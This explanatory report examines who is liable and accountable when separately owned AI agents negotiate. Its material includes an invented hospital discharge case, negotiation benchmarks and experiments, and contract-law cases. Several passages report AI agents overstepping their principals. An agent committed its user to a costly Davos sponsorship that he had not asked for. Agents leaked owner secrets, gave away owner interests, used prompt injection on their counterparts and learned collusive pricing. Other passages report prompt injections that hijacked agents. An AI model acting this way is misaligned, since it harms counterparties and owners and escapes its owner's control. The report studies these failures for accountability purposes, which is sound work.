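# Responsibility for decisions that emerge from negotiation between separately owned AI agents

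## What does it mean for a decision to emerge from negotiation between AI agents?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world, for example by sending offers and accepting terms. A few companies already send agents to bargain with outside parties, and as more do so, the other party will often have an agent too. The two agents exchange messages until they reach terms or give up. No person may have picked those terms, and neither agent could have set them alone, so in that sense the decision emerges from the negotiation. If the decision harms someone, the questions are who must pay, who must answer for it, and whether anyone should have approved it first.

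### Agents, owners and mandates

The agents discussed here are built around a large language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes the loop they run in. The model plans a step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action such as sending a message, and the result goes back to the model as input for planning the next step. An agent can therefore try a different offer when the other side turns one down.

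The *owner* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent negotiates. The *maker* is the company that developed the agent or the model inside it, and is often separate from the owner. For example, a hospital may rent its agent from a software supplier, which pays a third company for the model. Burgess (2026) points out in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that different people may design, own and operate the parts of a single agent, while none of them directly determines its behaviour.

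An owner gives its agent a *mandate*, meaning goals to pursue and limits to respect. Mandates can fail in ordinary ways. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, realises partway through several days of talks that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. An investigator can identify that failure. It is harder to identify what went wrong when every agent stays within its mandate and still agrees to something its owner would have refused.

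A *negotiated outcome* is the decision or set of terms that two or more agents reach by exchanging messages. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, imagine agents for authors and agents for users of their work settling access, credit and payment this way, without a person reading each deal. Current practice is more limited. Reid and colleagues report that the firm Pactum runs agents that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set parameters, but in mid-2026 people still negotiated for the suppliers. They call using agents on both sides a near-term extension of a working system.

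### How the agents find and message each other

Two agents with different owners need a common way to make contact. Google published an open standard for this, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) explains to developers in *A2A v1.0* that each agent publishes a small file, its "agent card", at a fixed address on its owner's web domain. The card lists the agent's identity, capabilities, contact address and authentication method. Another agent reads the card there or gets it from a registry, then sends a message containing text, files or structured data. The receiving agent may reply at once or open a "task", which has an identifier, a history and a state such as working, waiting for input, completed or rejected. The receiving agent returns the task's output as an "artifact", which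 in a negotiation might be an agreed schedule.

Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls agents "potentially opaque" and aims to let them work together without access to each other's internal state. An agent therefore cannot inspect its counterpart's tools, memory, model or plan. This is sensible for bargaining, since no seller wants the buyer to see its lowest acceptable price. But it also means that neither owner can see the limits the other has set for its agent, or check whether the two sets of limits are safe together.

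Ghumare describes A2A as a standard for one agent to *delegate* work to another, and much of the legal writing on interacting agents is also about delegation. In a 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog, Anita Srinivasan describes a coordinating agent that splits a user's request into subtasks and hands these to specialist agents from other companies, which may call on further agents. No human chose that combination of agents. But the whole chain serves one request, and one can use that request to check whether the result was what the user wanted.

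Unlike the chain, negotiation has no common starting point, so the question of whose request the agents were carrying out has no single answer. There are two owners, each of whom gains from terms that are worse for the other, and two mandates, each written without knowledge of the other. Control also differs. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent and can reconfigure any of them from systems in which several organisations share some rules but each controls only its own agents. The same few messages may contain both a negotiation and a chain, for instance when an agent that has just agreed on a delivery date passes the route planning to a third company's agent. Srinivasan's worry about missing records applies to both.

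### An invented case

This example and its figures are invented. A hospital in an EU country runs a discharge agent whose goal is to free beds. Its mandate allows it to send stable heart patients home from day 3 and to accept home checks up to 48 hours apart. A home-monitoring company runs a scheduling agent whose goal is to keep the number of checks down. Its mandate allows it to take patients from day 3 and to offer checks every 24 or 48 hours.

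For one patient, the hospital's agent first proposes discharge on day 3 with checks every 24 hours, and the company's agent proposes day 5 with checks every 48 hours. After a few messages, the hospital's agent accepts the less frequent checks and the company's agent accepts the earlier date, so the patient goes home on day 3 with checks every 48 hours. The risk of serious deterioration under each possible arrangement is as follows.

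| | Checks every 24 hours | Checks every 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Home on day 5 | 1% | 4% |
| Home on day 3 | 2% | 9% |

The safest arrangement carries a risk of 1%. Earlier discharge alone raises it to 2%, and less frequent checking alone raises it to 4%. The agreed plan combines both and carries a risk of 9%. Adding the two increases to the original risk would give 5%, so the other four points arise only when the two terms occur together. Even multiplying the effects, a doubling and a quadrupling, would give only 8%. A plausible medical reason is that a patient who leaves early is more likely to get worse at home, and with two days between checks, the problem can go unnoticed for longer.

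Both opening offers, at 2% and 4%, were safer than the deal. A compromise on a single term, such as price, lies between the opening positions, but a compromise on two terms that affect each other may not.

Neither human team would have accepted a day-3 discharge with checks every 48 hours. The hospital's cardiologists would have allowed 48-hour checks only for a patient who had stayed five days, and the company's nurses would have taken a day-3 patient only with daily checks. But each agent's mandate set a separate limit for each term, and nobody had written down that the permitted interval between checks depended on the day of discharge. Each concession was therefore within its agent's mandate. The patient deteriorates between two checks and suffers a loss of €400,000. Separate legal tests determine whether either owner was at fault and whose conduct caused the loss.

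### Paying, answering and approving

People who ask who is "responsible" for the patient's injury may mean different things. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm. *Accountability* is a duty to explain a decision and face consequences for it, whether or not compensation is due. *Human approval* is a rule that a named person must accept a decision before it takes effect. Accountability is the least settled of these terms. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. The definition used here is narrower than many of those.

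Accepting a decision, explaining it afterwards and paying for the harm can easily happen separately. Suppose a ward doctor had read the discharge plan and accepted it. The doctor later explains the decision to the health inspectorate and receives a reprimand, but a court finds that the patient has no claim in law, so the patient still bears the loss. Or suppose the doctor accepted the plan with one click among forty that morning, and the company's insurer pays the patient €400,000 in a settlement without any admission. Nobody ever explains why a day-3 patient went two days between checks. In the original case, both organisations might have to pay and to explain themselves, although no doctor saw the plan and no person accepted the decision before it took effect.

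### Many hands

Finding someone to answer for a joint result was already difficult before AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions in so many ways that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson did not conclude that nobody is responsible, and he thought the usual practice of blaming the hierarchy or the collective distorted the idea of responsibility.

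*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), a later restatement, sets two conditions for holding a person morally responsible for an outcome: the person's act or omission must be among its causes, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Most excuses in large organisations deny that one of these conditions is met, and Thompson thinks many of them fail. The hospital manager who wrote the discharge agent's mandate might plead ignorance of this particular deal. On Thompson's view, that plea fails if the manager should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable, even if the exact event was unforeseeable. Anyone who lets an agent trade one safety-relevant term against another might be expected to ask what happens when it concedes the wrong one.

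Even so, Thompson concedes that the harm can exceed the sum of the individual faults, so some of it remains unaccounted for after everyone has received a fair share of blame. In the hospital case, somebody on each side left one line out of a mandate, and a patient was seriously injured. For such cases, Thompson proposes naming particular people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure and correct it, so that someone can be held to account if it fails again. A hospital's board can appoint such a person for the hospital, but the dangerous combination arose between the hospital and the monitoring company, and no board has authority over both. The two organisations would have to agree on an overseer before they knew what that person needed to watch for.

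AI also increases the number of parties that contribute to a decision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) attribute the many-hands problem to different companies developing and deploying the parts of an agent, and argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not fix this fragmentation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility becomes diffuse across owners, users and designers.

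### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes the stronger claim that nobody is responsible, even in principle, for some machine actions. The argument starts from the premise that people are rightly responsible only for what they could control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for its use if it works as the operating manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible for the flaw if it does not.

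Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings in use, and the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent what it did. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge.

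The hospital would have lacked control over the result even if neither agent had learned anything and each had followed a fixed mandate, because it set its own agent's limits but had no say in the other agent's offers. This is consistent with how Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) correct the original argument in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that learning machines did not create the responsibility gap, since bureaucracies and corporations also produce it, and that it is really at least four gaps. The first concerns blame, and they read Matthias as describing only this one. Two concern explanation, one between persons and the other from public bodies to the public. The fourth is a failure of designers and users to recognise and act on their duty to prevent harm.

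Matthias wrote that a manufacturer who cannot predict a machine's behaviour can be neither morally responsible nor liable for it. The claim about moral responsibility is plausible, but the claim about liability is too broad, because the law sometimes makes people pay for things they could not control. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that under United States product liability a court usually disregards how much care the manufacturer took.

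*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the debate into "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be resolved, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb it. Much recent work is more practical and treats the gap as a lack of evidence or rules, both of which people could supply. Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation logs its own agent's activity, and that the two logs stay separate unless someone builds a way to link them. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified audits of incidents among agents, to produce the records needed for any finding of blame. On rules, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes the Emerging Payments Association Asia, an industry body, which found no agreed standard in the Asia-Pacific region for who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate. Srinivasan calls for both a record of every handoff between agents and explicit rules for dividing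 liability among their developers.

The practical line is right about a good deal, but better evidence would not be enough in the hospital case. A complete and trustworthy log would show two opening offers, two concessions and no breach of instructions by either agent. This would establish what happened, but not who pays. The standard that the payments industry lacks would not help either, because neither agent exceeded its mandate. The patient needs a rule for harm that arises while both agents keep within their limits. Even if a rule made the hospital pay, the patient would still not know who has to explain why nobody had considered the two terms together.

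## What outcomes do negotiating agents reach in experiments?

In the hospital case, both agents followed their instructions and the patient was still harmed. Experiments with negotiating agents can show how owners end up with bad deals, though not who should pay for harm like this. How a bad deal came about matters because the law treats different causes differently.

An agent might lose because it bargains badly against any opponent. A better agent would then have avoided the loss, and the people to ask about it are the owner who chose the agent and the maker who built it. An adequate agent might also lose to a stronger one, which does not prove that it was defective, just as losing to a better lawyer does not prove that one's own was negligent. Two equally good agents can also agree on something harmful because of how their concessions combine, and in that case giving both owners better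 agents would not help.

### Agents that bargain badly

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures individual agents' weaknesses by holding the other side fixed. In its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, 17 language models negotiated against the same scripted program over matters such as refunds, medical bills and private sales, so differences between their results come from the models. The program opens with an offer that favours its own side, closes a set fraction of the gap after each refusal, and accepts anything within its current limit. If the agent reveals the worst terms its owner would take, the program offers exactly those terms and makes no further concessions.

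The benchmark contains 252 situations and runs each under seven tactics, which include a false deadline, an invented legal cap and an instruction hidden in the program's message. Liu scored each model on 1,435 of the resulting 1,764 scenarios. A simulated owner specifies what the agent may accept alone and what it must ask about first, and sometimes tightens the limit partway through. To succeed, an agent had to reach the right outcome, which in a tenth of the scenarios meant walking away, and respect three duties that the law imposes on human agents: to accept nothing worse than the owner's limit, to stay within its authority, and to keep the owner's confidences.

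The best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, succeeded in 75% of scenarios, and the four weakest succeeded in 6% to 8%. A careful rule-based program succeeded in 92%, although Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios label sensitive documents. Across all the models, 48% of the 13,755 agreements involved a breach of at least one duty.

Many of these breaches would be hard for an owner to spot. Agents running on 16 of the 17 models told the other side their owner's limit more often than they accepted terms beyond it. In one dispute over an internet bill, the Gemma model wrote that its client would settle for $165, but would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The deal closed at $145. To the owner, this looks like a success at the bottom of the permitted range. Only someone who read the messages would learn that the agent had given away the rest of the range by revealing the limit.

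Liu also found the kind of failure that produced the mistaken server purchase described earlier. When the owner tightened the limit mid-negotiation, 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. Liu tested a check written in ordinary code on one model. It removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements but did nothing to stop the agent from disclosing secrets in its messages.

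These figures may not apply to the strongest commercial agents, because Liu tested only models with downloadable weights, none larger than 120 billion parameters, and switched off or limited their step-by-step reasoning. The scripted opponent is also harsher than a real one, since current models often fail to exploit the other side's limit even when they have learned it. But the benchmark shows that an agent can close a deal within its mandate and still serve its owner badly.

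*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which customer agents search for a business, ask questions and pay, and business agents answer and send priced proposals. The larger version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase was worth nothing unless it included everything the customer wanted, in which case it was worth twice the average price of the items, minus what the customer paid.

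When the search tool gave each customer agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But every model tended to take the first proposal it received. First proposals won between 60% and 100% of the time, and in some cases third proposals almost never won, so a business could gain more by replying quickly than by charging less. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though by their own figures it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 when choosing contractors.

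This is a weakness of the customer's agent. The business that answered first did nothing wrong, and it would have had no advantage if the customer's agent had waited for two more proposals. But the market's design can increase the customer's loss. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to one hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that an agent with more results contacts more unsuitable businesses, gets more poor proposals early on, and accepts one of them. If that is right, whoever runs the market also contributes to the loss, although they neither own nor made either agent. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may wait longer before buying.

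Sometimes the other side causes the failure on purpose, for example with a prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction so that it takes over the agent reading it. In Liu's benchmark, the models followed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the scenarios that contained one. Gemma-4-12B sent its owner's passport number and home address in reply to a fake "compliance check". Bansal and colleagues hid injections in businesses' descriptions of themselves. These often diverted every payment by GPT-4o and two smaller models to the dishonest business, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A better agent would have prevented these losses, but that does not excuse the party that planted the injection.

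Responsibility is less clear when no person chose the agent's tactics. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*, describes more than 180,000 negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents, over matters such as employment contracts and leases. Tactics emerged that made it harder for the opposing agent to represent its user. In one negotiation, an agent used prompt injection to try to get private information from its counterpart. If the agent's owner never asked for this, the owner can truthfully say that the deception was the agent's idea, but the other party was still subjected to it.

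### Agents of unequal strength

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which 69 of the AI company's employees let agents trade their belongings for them. The company's model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to haggle. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, bargained and closed deals in a Slack channel without checking back with anyone. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods.

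Anthropic ran three more copies of the market for comparison. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the advantage of having the stronger model. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model made no difference.

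| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average item sold for about $20, so the stronger model was worth about 12% or 13% of the price, whether it was buying or selling. Anthropic also reports that an Opus agent selling to a Haiku agent got $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both used Opus. The $5.55 gap overstates the effect because the two groups of deals did not involve the same items. The estimates in the table account for differences between items.

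Owners mostly did not notice that Haiku got them worse deals. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and when Anthropic asked them to rank the results, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. This ranking is weak evidence, since a split like that in such a small group could easily be chance, and a person may sincerely prefer Haiku's results. The fairness scores are stronger evidence, because the participants saw the results of all four markets and still rated the worse deals as fair. An owner in a real market would see only one result, so a worse deal would be even harder to notice.

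An owner with the weaker model would have struggled to make up for it by writing better instructions. Anthropic found that sellers who asked for aggressive negotiation got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After adjusting for those prices, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive negotiation did not pay less.

The loss probably came from the gap in bargaining ability between the agents. A buyer's extra $2.45 goes straight to the seller, so the result depends on how well each agent bargains relative to the other. However, Anthropic did not run an all-Haiku market, which would have shown how much of the loss disappears when both sides are equally weak. No one actually lost money by having Haiku, because every agent in the market that counted used Opus. The experiment's evidence of harm is limited to simulated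 losses of a few dollars among colleagues, and Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents in this way.

### Agents that know too little about their owners

A capable agent can also bargain well for something its owner does not want. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Either nobody had told the agent about the first snowboard, or nobody had done so in a way that prevented the purchase.

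In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and had an agent trade the book for one they would enjoy. Each also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent understood its owner. The agent put two books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would have achieved 50%.

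Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners. It re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough did slightly better, and that some of the more cooperative ones knowingly accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get something.

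The two ways of getting a worse book have different explanations. In the ordinary case, the agent did its best with what its owner had told it, so the shortfall came from the conversation in which the owner set the mandate. In the cooperative case, the agent gave up some of its owner's interest to benefit the other participants. Some owners would have approved, since only paperbacks were at stake, but a human agent who did the same with a client's money would need the client's permission.

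The hospital's agent also did not know how the two terms interact, although the hospital did, and better bargaining would not have supplied that knowledge. A stronger model might have worked it out from general medical knowledge, but the agent's mandate gave it no reason to look.

### Results that come from the interaction

*Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) is one of two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of giving each party its own agent. In four simulated settings where users drew on common resources, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. This suggests that separate representation can itself worsen outcomes, although sharing a resource differs somewhat from bargaining over a contract. A single agent could have compared the hospital's limits with the monitoring company's, but the hospital would have had to trust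 a supplier with its limits, or both would have had to trust an outsider.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents. Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs. They have trouble with peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Negotiation between two owners' agents always has both features. Anthropic also warns that quirks harmless in one agent can compound into a bad result for the group. *Agents of Chaos* observed that such chain reactions also diffuse responsibility.

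The hospital case shows how good bargaining can produce a harmful agreement. Each agent gives way on the term it cares less about. Negotiation teachers call this logrolling and recommend it because it usually leaves both sides better off than splitting every difference. Here it leads to the 9% plan. The patient would have been safer if either agent had been strong enough to hold out for its whole opening offer. Making the agents equally strong, the obvious remedy for what happened in Project Deal, would have made things worse for this patient because well-matched agents are more likely to find this trade.

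None of the bargaining experiments tests a case like this. Their agents settled prices, purchases and swaps, and a bad result left an owner with less money or less satisfied. No agreement put a third person's health at risk, and the researchers did not look for pairs of terms that are safe separately but dangerous together. The experiments provide good evidence that agents leak secrets, buy too early and lose to stronger agents, at least with the models tested. The hospital case shows that two competent agents could agree on something physically dangerous, but no one has yet measured how often this happens.

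*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) examined why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in a team checking less and more often ignoring problems or passing them on. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not.

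A safety lead can act for every member of a team because they share a task, but opposing negotiators do not share one. If the hospital named its own agent as safety lead, the company's agent would have reason to treat a request for daily checks as another bargaining move. As with Thompson's overseer, both organisations would have to agree on the lead, and the lead would need to see both sides' limits before either side made an offer.

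## Is each owner bound by what its agent agreed?

Nobody at the hospital or the monitoring company saw the discharge plan before the agents settled it, so either organisation might later deny that it agreed to anything. A court would probably reject that argument. Contract law has dealt with deals made by machines for decades and treats them as deals between the people or companies that use the machines. The outcome is less certain when an agent exceeds its mandate, or when one side gains from the other's obvious error.

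### Contracts that no person read

An article in the Solicitors Journal cites *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a 1971 English case about a car park with an automatic ticket machine, as an early basis for this approach. The contract was between the driver and the car park's operator, and the machine was only the means of making it.

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every state has enacted, also covers deals that machines make for both sides. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. The definition covers any program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each step, so it fits a negotiating AI agent. In their commentary, the drafters called such a program a tool and held its user responsible for the results.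 They also foresaw that software might learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition if it did.

Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. Ordinary contract law still determines its terms and whether a party can escape them.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed unexpected actions by automated systems in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation adopted in July 2024. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. Under Article 8, the other party cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

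Both conditions must hold, so an owner cannot escape a deal merely because its agent surprised it. The hospital would struggle to show either. Its mandate allowed discharge on day 3 and checks every 48 hours, so it is hard to call the combination unforeseeable, and nobody at the monitoring company was watching the negotiation.

### The comparison with human agents

Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, explains that US law must attribute everything an AI agent does to a person or company, even when the agent goes beyond what its user or developer intended. By contrast, a human agent binds the principal, the person it acts for, only if the agent had authority.

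*Actual authority* covers what the principal has told the agent to do and what the agent can reasonably infer that the principal wants. *Apparent authority* exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead the other party to reasonably believe that the agent may make the deal. An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have permission.

Suppose a human buyer had made the server purchase described earlier, after the company had cut the buyer's limit from $20,000 to $10,000. The buyer would have had no actual authority above $10,000. But if the company had told the seller about the first limit and not the change, the buyer would still have had apparent authority, and the company would have to pay. Hidden limits protect an owner only if the other side has no good reason to assume the agent has wider powers. An owner may give the other side such a reason by publishing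 an agent card that advertises its agent's ability to conclude purchases.

The hospital case is harder. A human discharge nurse with the same written mandate would probably have realised that permission for 48-hour checks did not cover patients leaving on day 3. Because actual authority depends on what an agent can reasonably infer, the nurse might have had no authority to accept the plan, even though it broke no written limit. The AI agent may have been capable of the same inference, but it is unclear whether a court should consider what this model could have inferred, or what a good model or a nurse would have inferred.

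Strictly speaking, American agency law does not apply to AI agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, requires an agent to be a person and excludes computer programs. A human who makes a deal for someone else without authority is usually liable to the other party for claiming to have it. An AI agent has no money and cannot be sued, so if its owner is not bound, the other party bears the loss unless it has a claim against someone else.

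### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known judgment on a bad deal between two programs comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange there, and B2C2 traded on it using software designed largely by Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems cut off the exchange's supply of outside market prices and left it with very few offers. Without enough market data, B2C2's program fell back on a price Boonen had set for that situation, which was 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

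Quoine's platform then calculated that some customers trading with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral. It automatically closed their positions by buying ether from B2C2's program. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market value of about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. One party's mistake does not usually undo a contract. In Singapore, the common law makes the contract void if the mistake concerns a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of it. A court can also set the contract aside in equity if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The judges therefore had to decide what B2C2 knew when its software made the trades.

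In 2020, a majority of the Court of Appeal examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew, because the programs were deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same outputs) and had no knowledge of their own. The majority asked whether he had set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit the mistake. Anything he learned later, up to the time of the trades, could also count. The trial judge had found no such knowledge. The majority added that the customers were mistaken about how the platform would work, and that the price was the one their orders had accepted. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

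Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades and their circumstances, because he thought it made little sense to look for the answer in what a programmer had been thinking months earlier. In his view, such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so he would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

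The majority's test is a poor fit for agents that run on language models. The Solicitors Journal points out that the case concerned deterministic software and did not directly address agents whose behaviour can vary. Boonen typed in the price of 10 bitcoin, so a court could ask him why, but no one types in a language model's offers. The maker trained the model without knowing about the deal, and the owner wrote a mandate without knowing what the other side would propose. If a court looks only at what these people knew in advance, it will rarely find that anyone knew of the other party's mistake, and an owner could keep a windfall because nobody had foreseen it.

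Unlike B2C2's program, a language model planning its next message might write that the other side has probably misplaced a decimal point and that it should accept quickly. If a human agent had that thought, the law would normally treat the principal as knowing it too. The majority's test is based on the assumption that only the people behind a program can know anything, so it has no obvious place for a mistake that the agent itself recognized in writing.

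Mance's test works better here, since a judge can apply it without identifying a mind behind the offer. But it is most effective when the error is obvious. Any trader would notice a price 250 times too high, but only someone with clinical training would notice a problem in a discharge plan with two terms that each look ordinary. The monitoring company's nurses had that training and would have refused the plan, so under Mance's test the hospital could at least argue that they would have recognised it as a mistake.

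### The Davos sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

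A human assistant with these instructions would probably have lacked actual authority for the sponsorship. Permission to arrange a talk might cover small expenses, but few people would take it to cover spending $31,000. Yao is more cautious and observes that when a user authorises broad outreach, the usual language of authorisation can support either conclusion. Yao asks whether the sponsorship was part of a plan that the user shared or a route the agent chose without ever presenting it to him.

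Apparent authority depends on how Heyneman presented the agent to the businessman. Sending an agent to make introductions would not normally suggest that it could buy a sponsorship. The businessman would have a stronger case if Heyneman had described the agent as able to make commitments for him, or had honoured similar deals before. The tool approach would be harsher on Heyneman than either form of authority, because he chose to use the agent and it sent the acceptance.

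Mistake is a weak defense. Heyneman was mistaken about what his agent was doing, but he would need to show that the businessman knew or should have known this. Companies do pay large sums for sponsorships at Davos, so the price alone was no warning. Heyneman's case would be stronger if the businessman knew he was negotiating with software for someone who had asked only for a talk. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals undo certain errors, but only those they made themselves when dealing with someone else's program, so it would not cover an error made by Heyneman's own program.

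If Swiss law governed the deal, it would offer a compromise. A person who has promised significantly more than they intended can avoid a contract for fundamental error, but must compensate the other party for relying on it if the error was careless. This seems a sensible way to treat an owner who gave an agent vague instructions and left it unsupervised. The businessman would recover what he had spent in reliance on the deal, but not the 24,000 francs. No court decided the matter, and Heyneman's payment shows only what he was willing to pay to get in.

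### Autonomy is not an excuse

Legislators and regulators have been firmer than the courts with owners who blame their agents. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. As Yao observes, the statute does not determine how to divide responsibility among the parties. In the hospital case, it would stop each owner from blaming its own agent, but each could still blame the other owner.

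In the UK, the main statements come from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), formed by the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. On 30 October 2026 the four regulators published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing rules apply to personal AI agents. In March, DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) had already stated the principle that autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". The March paper was meant to encourage debate and states that it is not policy.

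The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), one of the four, gave businesses more direct advice that month. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance covers duties to consumers, so it does not settle whether a deal between two companies' agents is binding.

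Owners can also be consumers, who usually know far less about their agents than the suppliers do. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) warned that a supplier's terms should not leave consumers surprised about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta had already made its terms fairer after talks with the regulator. Someone in Heyneman's position might therefore have a complaint against the agent's supplier, but the businessman in Davos could still demand his money.

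### High prices without an agreement

Courts applying contract law can find an agreement that no person made. Competition law has the opposite problem, because pricing agents can produce the effects of a cartel without agreeing on anything.

Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs each of them €6, to 100 customers a day. Both charge €10, split the customers equally and make €200 a day. If one cuts its price to €9, it wins every customer and makes €300 that day. The other then matches the price, and both make €150 a day, €50 less than before. After two days of matched prices, the first shop has lost the extra €100 it gained, and it falls further behind each day after that. A pricing agent told to maximise profit can learn that cutting the price lowers its profit in the long run, and so keep the price at €10. If the other shop's agent learns the same, customers keep paying the high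 price even though the agents have never exchanged a message.

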